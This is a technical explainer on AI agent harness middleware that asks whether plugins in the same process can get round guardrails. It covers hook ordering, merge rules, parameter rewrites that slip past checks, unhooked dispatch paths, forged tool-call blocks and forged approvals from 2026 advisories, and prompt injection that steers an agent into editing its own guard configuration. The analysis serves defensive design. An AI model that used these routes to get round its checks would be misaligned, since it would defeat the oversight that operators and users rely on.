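# Sealing agent middleware: whether plugins can bypass a guardrail in the same runtime

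## Agent middleware, plugins and what counts as a bypass

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that carries out actions for it. The model produces only text. The software, called the harness or agent runtime, builds the prompt, reads the model's output, runs tools (functions such as a web search or an email client), and adds the results to the next prompt. A tool call is model output that names a tool and gives its arguments in a fixed format.

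Some tools spend money, delete files or send private data elsewhere, so many harnesses let developers put checks around them. Middleware is code that runs before, after or around a model call or tool call. A guard is middleware that decides whether to allow an action, deny it or hold it for approval. Harnesses also load plugins, which are extensions, often from third parties, that add tools or change how existing ones work. If plugins and guards run in the same operating-system process, a plugin that loads later may be able to override, avoid or remove the guard. Sealing is meant to prevent this by stopping code that loads later from changing the guard, its policy or its place in the call path after start-up. How far sealing can succeed inside one process is partly a question about programming languages and partly an old question in operating-system security.

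### One tool call from text to effect

For example, an assistant might pay bills from a euro account through a tool `pay(recipient, amount)`. Its owner wants no single payment above 100 euros and installs a guard that denies larger amounts. The owner also installs a currency-conversion plugin so that payment requests can be in pounds. The harness loads the plugin after the guard.

Suppose the owner asks the agent to pay Ada 40 euros. The model outputs a tool call to `pay` with the arguments "Ada" and 40, and the harness parses that text into data. The dispatcher, the part of the harness that matches tool calls to functions, looks up `pay` in a table and calls the function it finds there. That function uses a stored bank credential to send a transfer request, and the bank moves the money. The harness then adds the returned confirmation to the conversation for the model's next turn.

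Middleware can attach at almost any point on this path. A hook is a named point in the harness at which registered code runs. OpenClaw, an open-source harness, has hooks before it chooses a model, before it builds the prompt, around the model's input and output, before and after a tool call, and before it writes a tool result into the transcript. Only code that runs before the transfer request can prevent the payment. OpenClaw's *Tool call policy hooks* states that using a transcript hook to stop the harness from recording a message does not block the tool that ran. The relevant hook is `before_tool_call`, whose handlers receive the tool's name and parameters and can block the call, ask for the user's approval, or change the parameters, as a currency converter needs to do.

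The *Hooks reference* for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, gives an example of how such a hook works. The model's output calls for a shell command that deletes a directory, `rm -rf /tmp/build`. Claude Code fires an event named `PreToolUse`, compares the tool's name with a matcher, and then checks whether the command is an `rm` command. Only if both match does it start a small script and pass it the call as structured data. The script finds the string `rm -rf` and prints a denial with a reason. Claude Code then blocks the call and gives the model the reason. If the script runs but prints nothing, the ordinary permission rules still determine whether the call is allowed.

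In this example, the script is the decision point because it computes the verdict, and Claude Code is the enforcement point because it stops the command. The script runs as a separate program with its own memory. Mistral's *Hooks* describes the same arrangement for the company's Vibe Code command-line agent, where hooks are the user's own shell commands. Other harnesses call a function directly. Snowflake's agent software calls registered callbacks, which can allow, block or modify the operation, and OpenClaw's plugin hooks run inside the harness process. Claude Code supports both kinds, since a plugin can also register JavaScript functions that run in Claude Code's own process. Even with an outside script, the harness controls whether the script starts and acts on its verdict, so the enforcement point remains in the same process as the in-process plugins.

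### The wrapper and the function inside it

The simplest guard is a wrapper, a function or object that stands in for another, runs a check, and then calls the original. For the payment tool it takes a few lines:

```
function pay(recipient, amount):
    bank.transfer(recipient, amount)

function limit(original):
    return function (recipient, amount):
        if amount > 100: raise Denied
        return original(recipient, amount)

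tools["pay"] = limit(pay)
```

After the last line, a dispatcher that looks up `tools["pay"]` finds the wrapper. The unguarded function must still exist because the wrapper calls it for every payment it permits. The wrapper keeps a reference to it under the name `original`.

Production code has the same structure. The published TypeScript source of one open-source coding agent contains a wrapper class whose constructor stores the original tool in a field. When the agent calls the wrapper's `execute` method, it first runs the registered handlers. If a handler returns a block or fails with an error, the method raises an error and the tool does not run. Otherwise, the method calls the original tool through the stored reference, using `this.tool.execute(...)`.

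Before the method runs any handlers, it checks whether any are registered, and if none are, it calls the original tool directly. The class therefore fails closed when a guard crashes but fails open when something has deleted the guard's registration. This is reasonable for a harness in which guards are optional, but it means the wrapper can be present and intact without checking anything.

### What a shared process shares

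An operating system assigns memory and permissions to each process. Modules within a process are a convenience for programmers, and the kernel does not track them.

The table `tools`, the wrapper, the handler list and any configuration object that holds the number 100 are in the same address space. If the currency plugin can get a reference to one of these objects and the object is writable, the plugin can change it. Programming languages differ in how well they can hide such references.

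Code in one process also tends to share built-in functions. In JavaScript and Python, much of the standard library exists once per running program, and code can replace parts of it while the program runs. If the guard also uses the language's built-in list search to check the recipient against a list of approved payees, a plugin can change the guard's verdicts by replacing the search function, without editing the guard's code.

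Plugins in the same process also share its operating-system privileges, because the kernel attaches the user identity, the file permissions and the right to open network connections to the process as a whole. If `pay` can read the bank credential from a file, so can the currency converter, and it can open its own connection to the bank. Security researchers use the term ambient authority for power that code has merely because of where it runs. With it, a plugin can write its own transfer request and bypass `limit` and everything around it.

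According to OpenClaw's *Plugin internals*, native plugins run without a sandbox in the same process as the Gateway, the harness's central server, and share the core code's process-level trust boundary. A malicious native plugin can therefore execute arbitrary code inside that process. A March 2026 security notice, which appears in the advisory database as GitLab's *OpenClaw plugin runtime command execution is part of trusted plugin boundary* (2026), clarifies that plugins are trusted code. According to the advisory's summary, they have the same operating-system privileges as the OpenClaw process. Under the notice, a plugin that runs commands is working as designed.

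OpenClaw checks what plugins register. Plugins enter their tools and hooks into a central registry, which the rest of the program reads, and the registry rejects conflicts such as two plugins claiming the same model-provider identifier. This catches accidental conflicts, but it does not stop code that has free access to the process holding the registry.

### Loaded later, or nearer to execution

A plugin can be "downstream" of the guard in load order, meaning that the harness loads it after the guard, or in the call path, meaning that it runs after the guard and nearer to the tool's effect. A plugin that is downstream in one sense can be upstream in the other, so it is ambiguous to say that the currency plugin is dangerous because it is "downstream".

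Suppose the converter is itself a wrapper and installs itself around whatever it finds in the table:

```
tools["pay"] = convert(tools["pay"])
```

The converter is now the outermost layer, so it receives a call for 90 pounds first. It converts the amount to 108 euros, at an assumed rate of 1.2, and passes the call to `limit`, which denies it. The guard therefore works even with a plugin that loaded later and runs further from execution.

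Now suppose the harness keeps a list of handlers, runs them in registration order, and calls the tool with the resulting parameters. The guard checks 90 and lets it through. The converter then turns 90 into 108, and `pay` sends 108 euros. With the same plugin and load order as before, the guard no longer enforces the limit.

Priorities further weaken the link between load order and execution order. According to OpenClaw's *Hook reference*, handlers with a higher priority run first, every handler starts at priority 0, and registration order only breaks ties. Running last does not guarantee control over the final parameters, because OpenClaw shows each handler the original parameters, not the rewrites that earlier handlers returned. "Loaded later" and "nearer to execution" are therefore safer phrases than "downstream".

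In the handler-list case, the guard ran and applied its rule correctly to the number it received, but it evaluated a payment of 90 and the bank made a payment of 108. This is a bypass because the payment took effect without the guard having evaluated it *as executed*. Proof that the guard ran therefore doesn't rule out a bypass unless the guard and the tool received the same input.

### Anderson's three requirements

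The standard for judging such a check comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report to the United States Air Force on computers shared at the same time by users who had different security clearances and could run their own programs. The threat was a legitimate user who writes a program to subvert the operating system from inside, which is close to the position of a plugin author. The remedy was a reference monitor, which checks every reference by a program to data, devices or other programs against a list of what that program may do. Anderson required the monitor to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough that people can be sure its analysis and tests are complete.

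`limit` is not tamper-proof if the currency plugin can change the table entry, the number 100 or a function the comparison relies on. Even a bug-free wrapper can fail this requirement, because being tamper-proof depends on what other code can do to the wrapper.

The monitor must always be invoked, a requirement later writers call complete mediation, so every route to a transfer must pass through `limit`. These routes include the table entry, a leftover reference to the original `pay`, a second tool that calls the bank itself, such as one for splitting restaurant bills, and a plugin with its own network connection. Anderson concluded that if the check does not apply to some group of programs, those programs are part of the security apparatus and must themselves be tamper-proof and small enough to verify. By this reasoning, a currency converter plugin that can reach the bank unchecked is part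 of the payment guard, and someone should review it as such.

Smallness is harder to achieve than it looks, even though `limit` is only a few lines long. The property "no payment above 100 euros" also depends on the harness, the language runtime, each plugin and each library the plugins bring with them, since any of these could undo the check. All the code that must behave correctly for a security property to hold is called the trusted computing base, and in a shared process it grows with every plugin installed.

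Anderson applied the requirements to a real system, the HIS 635 mainframe running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware had a bounds register, a kind of reference monitor, that confined each user's program to its own memory. But programs had to use the operating system's supervisor for input and output, and most of the supervisor ran with bounds checking suspended, so the monitor was not always invoked. Treating the supervisor as the monitor would make the monitor 200,000 to 300,000 instructions long, well beyond complete analysis. Anderson took the success of several penetration exercises as enough evidence that the system was not tamperproof. A harness with in-process plugins has the same problem, because other code can bypass `limit`, and nobody can verify the whole process if that is treated as the monitor instead.

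Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, applied these requirements to an agent gate that their own company sells. The gate is a hook that runs as a separate process and classifies each command before the agent executes it. They report that it is always invoked, only partly tamper-proof, and verifiable only through a syntactic matcher that an adversary can evade. An agent with a shell on the same machine can edit the configuration that installs the hook, and nothing in the gate prevents this. The claim that the gate is always invoked seems too generous, because they concede in the same passage that the agent could call a tool by a path the hook does not cover. The classifier's rules are also proprietary, so outsiders can rerun it but cannot analyse it as Anderson intended.

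### Four sources of trouble

Whether these failures matter depends on what the guardrail has to stop, because a defence that is sufficient in one case can be useless in another.

A careless plugin works as its author intended, but the author never thought about guards. Examples are the converter in the handler list and a bill-splitting tool that calls the bank directly because that was the shortest way to write it. Nobody is trying to get past the limit, so documentation, a sensible default order and a test with a payment of 90 pounds would prevent or catch most such cases.

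A buggy plugin does something its author did not intend. It might read an exchange rate of 1.2 as 12 and turn 40 pounds into 480 euros, or stop halfway through an update and leave a shared setting in an inconsistent state. OpenClaw warns that a plugin bug can crash or destabilise its Gateway. It helps to check the values the tool will actually receive, as late as possible, and to treat errors as denials. A guard that checks the final amount will deny 480 euros regardless of how the figure was produced.

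A malicious plugin changes the reasoning because its author can read the guard's source and pick whichever route is open. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, Anderson (1972) argued that operating systems were not secure just because they already had to survive buggy programs. The systems of the time gave limited protection against accidental violations and virtually none against deliberate ones. Testing also helps less against a malicious plugin. Anderson observed that when a team of hired attackers fails to break into a system, its security is still unknown. Similarly, even if every well-meaning plugin passes a test suite, we learn little about a plugin whose author has read the suite.

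The remaining source has no code in the process. A web page, an email or a document can contain text that steers the model towards actions its user never asked for, an attack known as prompt injection. This text reaches the guard only through the tool calls the model makes, so it cannot swap a built-in function or follow a reference in memory. Skills, which are packages of written instructions for agents, act through the same channel. Taneja and Weber tested 53 benign skills that a public registry had cleared but that documented an action their gate never lets an agent take unattended, such as running code straight from the network. A live agent attempted such an action with 23 of them, and the gate stopped all 23. The vendor ran this test itself, on one model and without an adversary. It still shows a favourable case for a guard, in which text changed what the agent tried to do but each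 attempt reached the check as an ordinary tool call.

An in-process guard can be quite strong against a model steered by injected text and nearly useless against a malicious plugin. This difference holds when the assistant's only tool is `pay`, but disappears once the tools are powerful enough. If the assistant has a general shell or can edit files in its own installation directory, injected text can lead it to rewrite the guard's configuration or install a plugin, which gives the attacker code in the process.

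### Bypass and misjudgement

A guard can also fail when it is in the right place. Suppose the model makes three payments of 90 euros to the same recipient. `limit` receives each one, evaluates exactly what the bank will execute, and allows it. The owner may be unhappy, but the fault is in the rule, which ignores running totals. This is misjudgement, and sealing the guard would not prevent it.

Taneja and Weber measured this kind of failure separately. They took commands with undisputed effects, rewrote them by eight techniques into 59 equivalent forms, and counted how often the gate still assigned a class at least as severe as the original's. It always did when the rewrite only put the command inside another shell call or chained it to harmless ones. It missed all three cases in which the rewrite split a download and its execution into separate commands. The gate's success rate averaged 52%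 across techniques but was 75% across individual cases, because most cases came from the easy techniques. The gate received and classified every command, so these are classification errors, and the remedy is a classifier that parses shell grammar and keeps track of earlier commands.

Bypasses need different repairs: closing a route, correcting the execution order, protecting a reference, or moving the bank credential to where plugins cannot read it. Whether a failure is a bypass or a misjudgment depends on which guard is being considered. If the model writes a script that contacts the bank and runs it through a shell tool, it bypasses the payment guard, `limit`, which never receives the payment. A guard on the shell tool does receive the command, and if it lets the script through, it has misjudged.

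## How hook order and merge rules decide which check prevails

When several plugins attach to the same hook, the harness needs a rule for combining their results. For a single payment, one plugin might return nothing, another might request the user's approval, and a third might change the amount. Under some of the rules in use, a payment can exceed the limit even though no plugin is malicious.

### Nested layers and ordered lists

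In nested middleware, each layer receives the call and a function that continues to the next layer. In the innermost layer, that function runs the tool. For example, `limit` calls `original` for amounts up to 100 and raises an error for anything larger. LangChain, a framework for building agents, lets a wrapping hook call the next handler zero times to cut the call short, once in the normal case, or several times to retry (*Custom middleware*).

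If an outer layer doesn't continue, neither the layers inside it nor the tool will run, so skipping a guard further in does no harm. But suppose a retry layer inside `limit` calls `pay` again after a timeout, although the bank had carried out the first request. The bank then makes two payments of 90 euros, and `limit` has checked only one. A guard inside the retry layer would have received both attempts and could have counted them.

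When handlers are in an ordered list, the harness calls them one by one, collects what they return, and then decides whether to run the tool. No handler holds a continuation, so the outcome depends on the harness's rules for which handler runs first, which return values end the loop, and what a later handler receives after an earlier one has changed the arguments.

### Taking the strictest verdict

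Verdicts are easy to combine if plugins can't change arguments. GitHub's development kit for its Copilot agent uses three of them: allow, deny, and ask, which puts the question to the user. They have a natural order of strictness:

allow < ask < deny

Suppose the handlers g₁ to gₙ each return a verdict on the arguments *a*, and the harness takes the strictest:

V(*a*) = max(g₁(*a*), …, gₙ(*a*))

A maximum is the same in any order, so load order and priority don't affect the result. Adding a handler can't lower the maximum, so a new plugin can turn "allow" into "ask" or "deny" but never the reverse. A handler whose checks don't apply returns "allow". The owner can install the currency plugin without rereading the guard's code, because a payment that `limit` denies stays denied whatever verdict the plugin returns. The drawback is that any plugin can stop the assistant from working, though the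 owner will at least notice.

None of this holds if "allow" can end the loop. If a contacts plugin recognises Ada and returns "allow", and the harness accepts the first answer it gets, `limit` never runs unless it loaded first.

The harness also needs a rule for what to do when a guard crashes or times out. Only denying the call keeps the guarantee, since otherwise a crash removes the limit. Mistral's Vibe Code has a `strict` setting for hooks that does this, but it is off by default, so a failed hook produces a warning and the call continues. *Agent guard framework integrations*, documentation from Arcjet, which sells policy checks for agents, describes both approaches. A direct call to Arcjet's guard function allows the action if the check can't finish, while nearly all of its ready-made wrappers for agent frameworks deny it by default.

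### Why rewriting breaks the rule

If a hook rewrites the arguments, the guard evaluates *a* but the tool runs with *a′*. V(*a*) = allow does not mean that *a′* is allowed, so the harness must also ensure that the tool runs with *a′* only if the guards allowed *a′* or asked the user, who approved it.

Some rewrites meet the condition without a new check. Lowering the amount, for instance, can't put it over a maximum. But the harness has no information about what each guard checks, and a plugin that lowers the amount might also change the recipient.

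Rewrites also depend on order in a way that verdicts don't. Suppose the converter multiplies pounds by 1.2 and another plugin adds a fee of 2. A payment of 81.50 pounds becomes 99.80 euros if the conversion comes first and 100.20 if the fee comes first. The order of two benign plugins therefore decides whether the payment is within the limit, and a guard can check this correctly only if it receives the final amount.

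A hook may even change which tool runs. In Strands Agents, another agent framework, a callback can select a replacement tool, and if several do, the last selection applies. The condition therefore has to cover the tool and its arguments together.

A merge rule can make the condition impossible to meet from within the hook, as in TanStack AI, a TypeScript library. Its middleware can let a call pass, rewrite the arguments, skip the tool or abort the run. TanStack calls the composition "first-win": the first middleware to return a decision prevails, and the others don't run for that call. A rewrite counts as a decision. If the converter comes first, it returns 108 euros and the harness skips `limit`. If `limit` comes first, it lets 90 through and the converter then returns 108. TanStack's current documentation keeps this rule for the hook, so neither order seems to enforce the limit on the final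 amount. The owner would have to merge the two plugins or put the check in the tool itself.

### OpenClaw's rules for `before_tool_call`

According to OpenClaw, when a `before_tool_call` handler returns `block: true`, the harness stops the call and skips all lower-priority handlers. `block: false` counts as no decision, so a plugin can't use it to clear a call that another plugin blocks. An approval request pauses the run until the user answers, and an unanswered request counts as a denial. A lower-priority handler can still block the call after another handler has requested approval.

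Together, these rules make the strictest verdict prevail. If any handler blocks, the result is a denial, regardless of that handler's place in the order. If none blocks but at least one asks for approval, the user decides. A hook also can't allow anything that OpenClaw's sandbox, command approvals or channel policies forbid.

Order still affects which question the user gets, because the first approval request takes precedence. Suppose the currency plugin sends the request "Use today's exchange rate?" and a guard further down the list sends "Pay a recipient you have never paid before?". OpenClaw's documentation doesn't describe merging the two, so the user would presumably answer only the exchange rate question.

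Parameters follow different rules. Each handler works on its own copy of the original event, and the last returned `params` replaces any earlier one until a handler requests approval. That request freezes the parameters selected so far, and later handlers can block the call but can't change it. An earlier version of OpenClaw's guide stated only that `params` rewrites the parameters for execution and didn't explain what happens when two plugins rewrite them.

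The isolated copies stop handlers from corrupting each other's input and keep verdicts from depending on order. They also prevent the usual remedy, running the guard last, from working here. The problem doesn't arise for the native tools of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which OpenClaw can also run, because OpenClaw rejects parameter rewrites for these tools and lets hooks only observe or block.

### A check on 80 and a payment of 8,000

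Suppose the developer of the currency plugin releases a version that returns amounts in cents, because many payment services expect whole cents. The owner's `pay` tool still expects euros. The owner asks the agent to pay Ada 80 euros.

1. OpenClaw creates an event with the amount 80.
2. `limit`, at priority 50, receives a copy with 80 and returns nothing.
3. The currency plugin, at priority 0, receives a copy with 80 and returns `params` with the amount 8000.
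4. Since no handler has blocked the call or requested approval, the last returned parameters apply, and OpenClaw calls `pay("Ada", 8000)`.

Reversing the priorities doesn't help. The currency plugin returns 8,000 first. `limit` then receives a fresh copy with 80 and returns nothing, so 8,000 is still the last rewrite.

This is an inference from the documented rules, and nobody has reported a test that confirms it. It would be wrong if OpenClaw ran the handlers again on the final parameters, but the documentation describes no second pass. The title of an OpenClaw code change, *fix(hooks): deduplicate before_tool_call hook in toToolDefinitions*, also points to a single pass, though the only support for this is an unofficial mirror of the change. The sandbox and the other policies still apply, but they cover commands, senders and channels, not the size of a payment.

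An approval request helps only if it comes before other plugins change the parameters. Suppose `limit` asks the user about any payment above 50 euros. If it runs before the currency plugin, the request freezes the amount at 80 and the plugin can't change it. If it runs afterwards, the request freezes the amount at 8,000, but `limit` still asks "Pay Ada 80 euros?" because it takes the amount from its own copy of the event. Unless the approval screen shows the frozen parameters separately, the user approves a payment 100 times larger than the question states.

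Vibe Code avoids this mismatch. Mistral specifies that the permission prompt shows the rewritten arguments and that the tool runs with them. The harness also validates each rewrite against the tool's schema, which lists the permitted fields and types, and denies the call if validation fails. The schema check would accept 8,000 because it is a valid number, but the user would see that figure in the prompt.

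Under the existing rules, an OpenClaw guard's only defence is to return the parameters it checked. If `limit` runs last and returns 80, that is the last rewrite, so the bank pays the amount the guard evaluated. But this also discards every legitimate conversion, and it fails if another plugin runs later.

### Policies that run before ordinary hooks

OpenClaw has a separate tier for more important checks, which it calls trusted tool policies. Policies that come with the harness run first, policies from installed plugins follow in load order, and ordinary `before_tool_call` hooks run last. The owner must explicitly enable an installed plugin before it can use the tier, and OpenClaw rejects any policy identifier that the plugin has not declared in advance. OpenClaw reserves the tier for checks that the host trusts and gives budget enforcement as an example, so `limit` would belong there. Since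 OpenClaw treats all native plugins as trusted code, the tier separates plugins by their task more than by how far the owner trusts them.

An ordinary plugin can't prevent a trusted policy from running, because the policy's tier runs before any ordinary handler can return a block. Among ordinary hooks, when one handler returns a block, the handlers below it don't run, so a guard meant to log every attempted payment would miss those blocked by a handler above it.

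But a trusted policy also runs before any ordinary handler can return new parameters. In the cents example, a trusted budget policy would receive 80 and let it pass, and the currency plugin would then return 8,000. No documented rule freezes the parameters once a trusted policy passes a call. A check that must never be skipped should run first, but a check on the final amount needs to run after the last rewrite.

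### Four other frameworks

LangChain's documentation recommends placing critical middleware first in the list. Hooks before a model call run in list order, hooks after it run in reverse, and wrapping hooks nest with the first middleware outermost. No other middleware in the list can keep the first one from running, so the advice suits access checks and logging. It doesn't suit a payment limit, because LangChain lists transformation among the uses of wrapping hooks, and a converter later in the list can change the amount after the outermost guard has approved it. `limit` should be last so that it checks the amount the tool will receive.

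Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) distinguishes plugins, which apply to every agent in an application, from callbacks, which belong to one agent. ADK's *Plugins* recommends plugins for security checks. Plugins run in list order, before any agent callbacks, and the first one to return a value ends the sequence. This rule resembles TanStack's, but ADK has no return value that means "allow and stop checking". A value returned before a tool call replaces the tool's result, and the tool doesn't run. If a plugin answers from a cache, the guard may not run, but the payment isn't made either.

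Rewriting is a problem in ADK too. A plugin can change the tool's input and return nothing. According to ADK's *Class BasePlugin*, the change passes to the next plugin and then to the agent callbacks, which can change the input again. A guard installed as a plugin, as ADK recommends, therefore runs before some of the code that can alter the amount. Arcjet warns of another problem: in Python, a guard that returns an empty dictionary hasn't denied the call, so the tool would run.

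ADK offers a related safeguard in its Tool Call Integrity plugin. The plugin uses a secret key to sign each tool call stored in the session and runs the tool only if the signature still matches. According to ADK, the plugin doesn't check tools that run as workflow steps. A matching signature shows that the stored call hasn't changed since signing, but not that any guard approved it.

Microsoft's *Agent Middleware* describes two nested levels of middleware in Microsoft Agent Framework. Agent-level middleware applies to every run and wraps run-level middleware, which applies to a single request. In Python, all layers share one context object and change it directly, and any layer can end the call early or replace the result. If a company checks its payment limit at the agent level, middleware that a developer adds for one request can therefore change the arguments after the check. In the .NET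 version, middleware can also change which function the framework calls.

Pi, a coding agent, runs handlers in the order its extensions load and register them. Pi's *Extensions* states that later handlers receive the changes earlier ones made to a tool call's input, so a guard in the extension that loads last checks the final arguments. Pi has no way to unregister a tool, but an extension can register it again, for instance to hide it. Pi is stricter about outside tool servers and rejects a server name that another extension has already taken. Extensions can attach hints to their tools, such as "read-only" or "destructive", and a permission extension can use these to decide which calls need approval. Pi doesn't verify the hints, so a guard that relies on them can misjudge a tool that its author labeled incorrectly.

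The last column of the table follows from the documented rules and applies to a guard that doesn't rewrite anything itself.

| Framework | Runs first | Ends the sequence | Next handler receives after a rewrite | Position that checks the final arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | First in the list, as the outermost layer | Any layer that doesn't continue | The rewritten call | Last in the list |
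| ADK | Plugins in list order, then agent callbacks | Any returned value, and the tool doesn't run | The rewritten arguments | Last agent callback |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Agent-level middleware | Any layer that doesn't continue | The shared, changed context | Last run-level middleware |
| Pi | The extension that loaded first | A block | The changed input | The extension that loaded last |
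| OpenClaw | Trusted policies, then hooks by priority | A block | The original parameters | None |
| TanStack AI | First in the list | Any decision, including a rewrite | Nothing, because it doesn't run | None |

### Checking labels instead of arguments

Microsoft also ships FIDES (Flow Integrity Deterministic Enforcement System), a guard built from this middleware. It is experimental and so far available only in Python. Each piece of content carries an integrity label (trusted or untrusted) and a confidentiality label (public, private or user identity). One middleware component tracks the labels through tool calls, and another checks them before each tool runs. When pieces of content combine, FIDES keeps the most restrictive label on each scale. This is the same maximum rule as for verdicts, so the result again doesn't depend on order.

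Microsoft illustrates this with an agent that sorts bug reports. An attacker's report contains an instruction to read a file of secrets and post its contents as a public comment. If the model follows the instruction and reads the file, the "private" label on the file's contents spreads to the whole context. The comment tool accepts only public context, so FIDES blocks the call.

This kind of verdict depends on the context, not the arguments, so a plugin can't change it by rewriting an argument. If the owner sets `pay` to refuse untrusted context, FIDES refuses a payment of 80 as well as one of 8,000, so these labels can't express a limit of 100 euros. The maximum rule is also conservative, because once untrusted text enters the context, the rest of the run counts as untrusted unless the developer explicitly removes that text. An optional setting turns every refusal into an approval request,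 which lowers "deny" to "ask".

### What the Agent Control Specification standardises

An organisation that uses several of these frameworks has to write its payment limit separately for each. Microsoft's open Agent Control Specification, which has a reference implementation, is meant to make one policy work in all of them. It defines eight points at which a harness can consult a policy: when the agent starts up and shuts down, when input arrives and output leaves, and before and after each model call and tool call.

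At each point, the harness passes a snapshot of the situation, and the specification's software turns it into a standard input for the policy. That input contains the item being evaluated, such as the tool's arguments, as well as the wider context, the tool's security labels and any findings from classifiers. The policy returns allow, warn, deny or escalate ("escalate" is roughly equivalent to "ask"). If a policy or its evidence fails, the specification requires the check to fail closed.

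In Microsoft's example, an email agent must not email anyone outside the company. A configuration file attaches one policy to the point before a tool call. A Python program and a Node program load the same file, and both get a denial for the same outside address. This consistency across programming languages, which Microsoft tests, makes a policy portable and lets a security team review it in one place.

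The harness still controls when to take the snapshot, and it applies the verdict itself. The specification attaches to hooks that each framework already has, so a policy runs when its hook runs. If a framework takes the snapshot before another plugin converts euros to cents, the policy correctly allows a payment of 80, but the tool pays 8,000. The policy also keeps no state between calls, so a limit on total spending works only if the harness includes earlier payments in the snapshot.

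### Repairs in the dispatcher

The most direct repair is to separate rewriting from checking. The dispatcher lets all plugins change the arguments first and then gives the result to the guards:

```
function dispatch(tool, args):
    for rewrite in rewriters:
        args = rewrite(tool, args)
    final = frozen_copy(args)
    verdict = strictest(guard(tool, final) for guard in guards)
    if verdict == ASK: verdict = ask_user(tool, final)
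    if verdict != ALLOW: raise Denied
    return tool.run(final)
```

In the cents example, `final` contains 8,000 and `limit` denies the payment. The guards, the user and the tool all receive the same object, so the condition on rewrites holds for every plugin that uses these hooks. The order of the rewriters still affects the amount, but the guards now check the resulting amount, and they can run in any order.

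The frozen copy must include nested objects, because a plugin that keeps a reference to an inner list of recipients could otherwise change it between the check and the payment. Guards must not rewrite anything, so code that removes a credit card number from a message belongs among the rewriters. An error in a guard must count as a denial. A retry must go through `dispatch` again instead of calling `tool.run` directly. If `guards` is empty, the strictest verdict stays at "allow" because no guard raises it, so a harness that is supposed to have a payment limit should refuse to run `pay` if that guard is missing.

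An action can also depend on inputs other than its arguments. In OpenClaw, plugins can add environment variables to a shell command, and these can change which program or library the command uses. OpenClaw applies a fixed host policy that drops the variable controlling where the system looks for programs, along with those that affect library loading, network proxies and certificate checks. It includes the remaining variables in its approval and audit records. The policy filters variables by name, regardless of which plugin supplied them.

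Developers who can't change the dispatcher can get much of the same protection by placing the guard around the tool's function, inside all other middleware. Arcjet does this in several frameworks. It cautions that the wrapper has to match the framework, because a wrapper made for another framework may miss the code path that runs and leave the tool unguarded.

Priority numbers can't reserve the last position. If `limit` registers at priority −1000 to run last, another plugin can register at −1001, perhaps because its author also wanted it to run last. The harness has to provide a separate final tier that runs after all rewriting and accepts only policies the owner has named. OpenClaw already applies this admission rule to its trusted policies, which must declare identifiers and be explicitly enabled, but they run at the start of the sequence. A second such tier at the end, checking the final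 parameters, would have stopped the 8,000-euro payment.

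## Actions that never reach the check

A guard that runs last in the dispatcher checks the final arguments of every call the dispatcher handles. It does not check calls that start a tool some other way. In several security flaws published in 2026, the guard was intact but an action took effect without passing it. Some harnesses had a second route to the tool with no hook on it. Others accepted proof of authorisation that an attacker could produce. In a few cases, the check interpreted an action differently from the program that carried it out.

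### A second route to the tool

Suppose the payment assistant's developer adds a typed command, so that the owner can pay Ada without waiting for the model:

```
function on_model_output(call):
    dispatch(call.tool, call.args)

function on_command(tool, args):
    tools[tool].run(args)
```

The new function skips `dispatch`, though it looks harmless because the owner typed the command. If `limit` is a hook inside `dispatch`, it never receives the payment. A wrapper stored in the table would still receive the payment, because both functions look up the tool there.

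In OpenClaw versions before 2026.5.6, some skill commands went through a dispatch path that skipped the `before_tool_call` hook, according to *CVE-2026-53845* (2026), a record published by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. An attacker who sent commands along this path could avoid the policies and auditing attached to the hook, so any log kept through the hook would not have included those calls.

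The record rates the flaw's severity at only 2.3 out of 10 under the current version of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), and 4.3 under the older one. A general score can't reflect what each owner put in the hook. If an owner set a payment limit only there, payments on this route had no limit.

Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) describes tests by Elad Meged of the security firm Novee on Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, in the configuration that Google recommends for automated workflows with untrusted input. At the point of execution, the harness didn't enforce a restriction that the operator had set. The resulting advisory also has the maximum score, 10.0.

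Meged also tested Anthropic's automated workflow for Claude Code, in which an agent reads bug reports in a public repository. The harness approved a command because it looked safe, then published the command's output by default, leaking secrets. Publishing text is also an effect, so a harness that checks only commands can still leak secrets through the text it publishes.

### What counts as proof of authorisation

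A dispatcher that handles every call still has to check which calls are genuine. At the Black Hat USA conference in August 2026, Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi presented CoreBreak, a group of flaws in agent software from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google and Vercel. According to The Hacker News' *AWS, Google, and Vercel Agent Flaws Let Attackers Trigger Tools* (2026), the affected software could run a tool without verifying that a model turn had authorised it. On several attack paths the model never ran, so instructions in the system prompt and filters on the model's output had no effect.

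A payment limit placed directly around `pay` could still have denied a forged payment of 8,000 euros. It would have allowed a forged payment of 90 euros, because `limit` checks only the amount and relies on the rest of the harness to check that somebody asked for the payment.

In Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's hosted agent service, callers send the conversation to the harness as a list of messages. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026), if the latest message contained a block formatted as a tool call, the harness could run the named tool without calling the model. The harness treated a block with that format and position as the model's output, even if the caller had written it. The attacker had to be an authenticated user and could reach only the tools configured for that harness. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026) lists a severity of 8.6. The server now rejects caller-supplied tool-call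 blocks in the final message before the request reaches the agent's event loop.

The flaw in Google's ADK concerned human approval. Google's *Get action confirmation for ADK Tools* describes how developers can wrap a tool so that it runs only after a person confirms the call. ADK treated a confirmation response in the session history as proof of that approval. According to the US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-18236 Detail* (2026), ADK failed to verify that the tool belonged to the agent, that the tool required confirmation, and that the confirmed arguments matched the original call. An attacker who could insert events into the history could therefore forge an approval. In the payment assistant, the owner's approval of 40 euros for Ada could release a different amount to someone else. Google rated the flaw 9.3, the highest score in the group.

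Google fixed this in ADK 2.5.0. *CVE-2026-18236*, a summary by the software vendor Action1, says the update validates the confirmation workflow more strictly, including what each request belongs to. *CoreBreak*, a security blog post on trackr.live, notes that an approval logged before version 2.5.0 doesn't by itself prove that the person approved the tool and arguments that ran.

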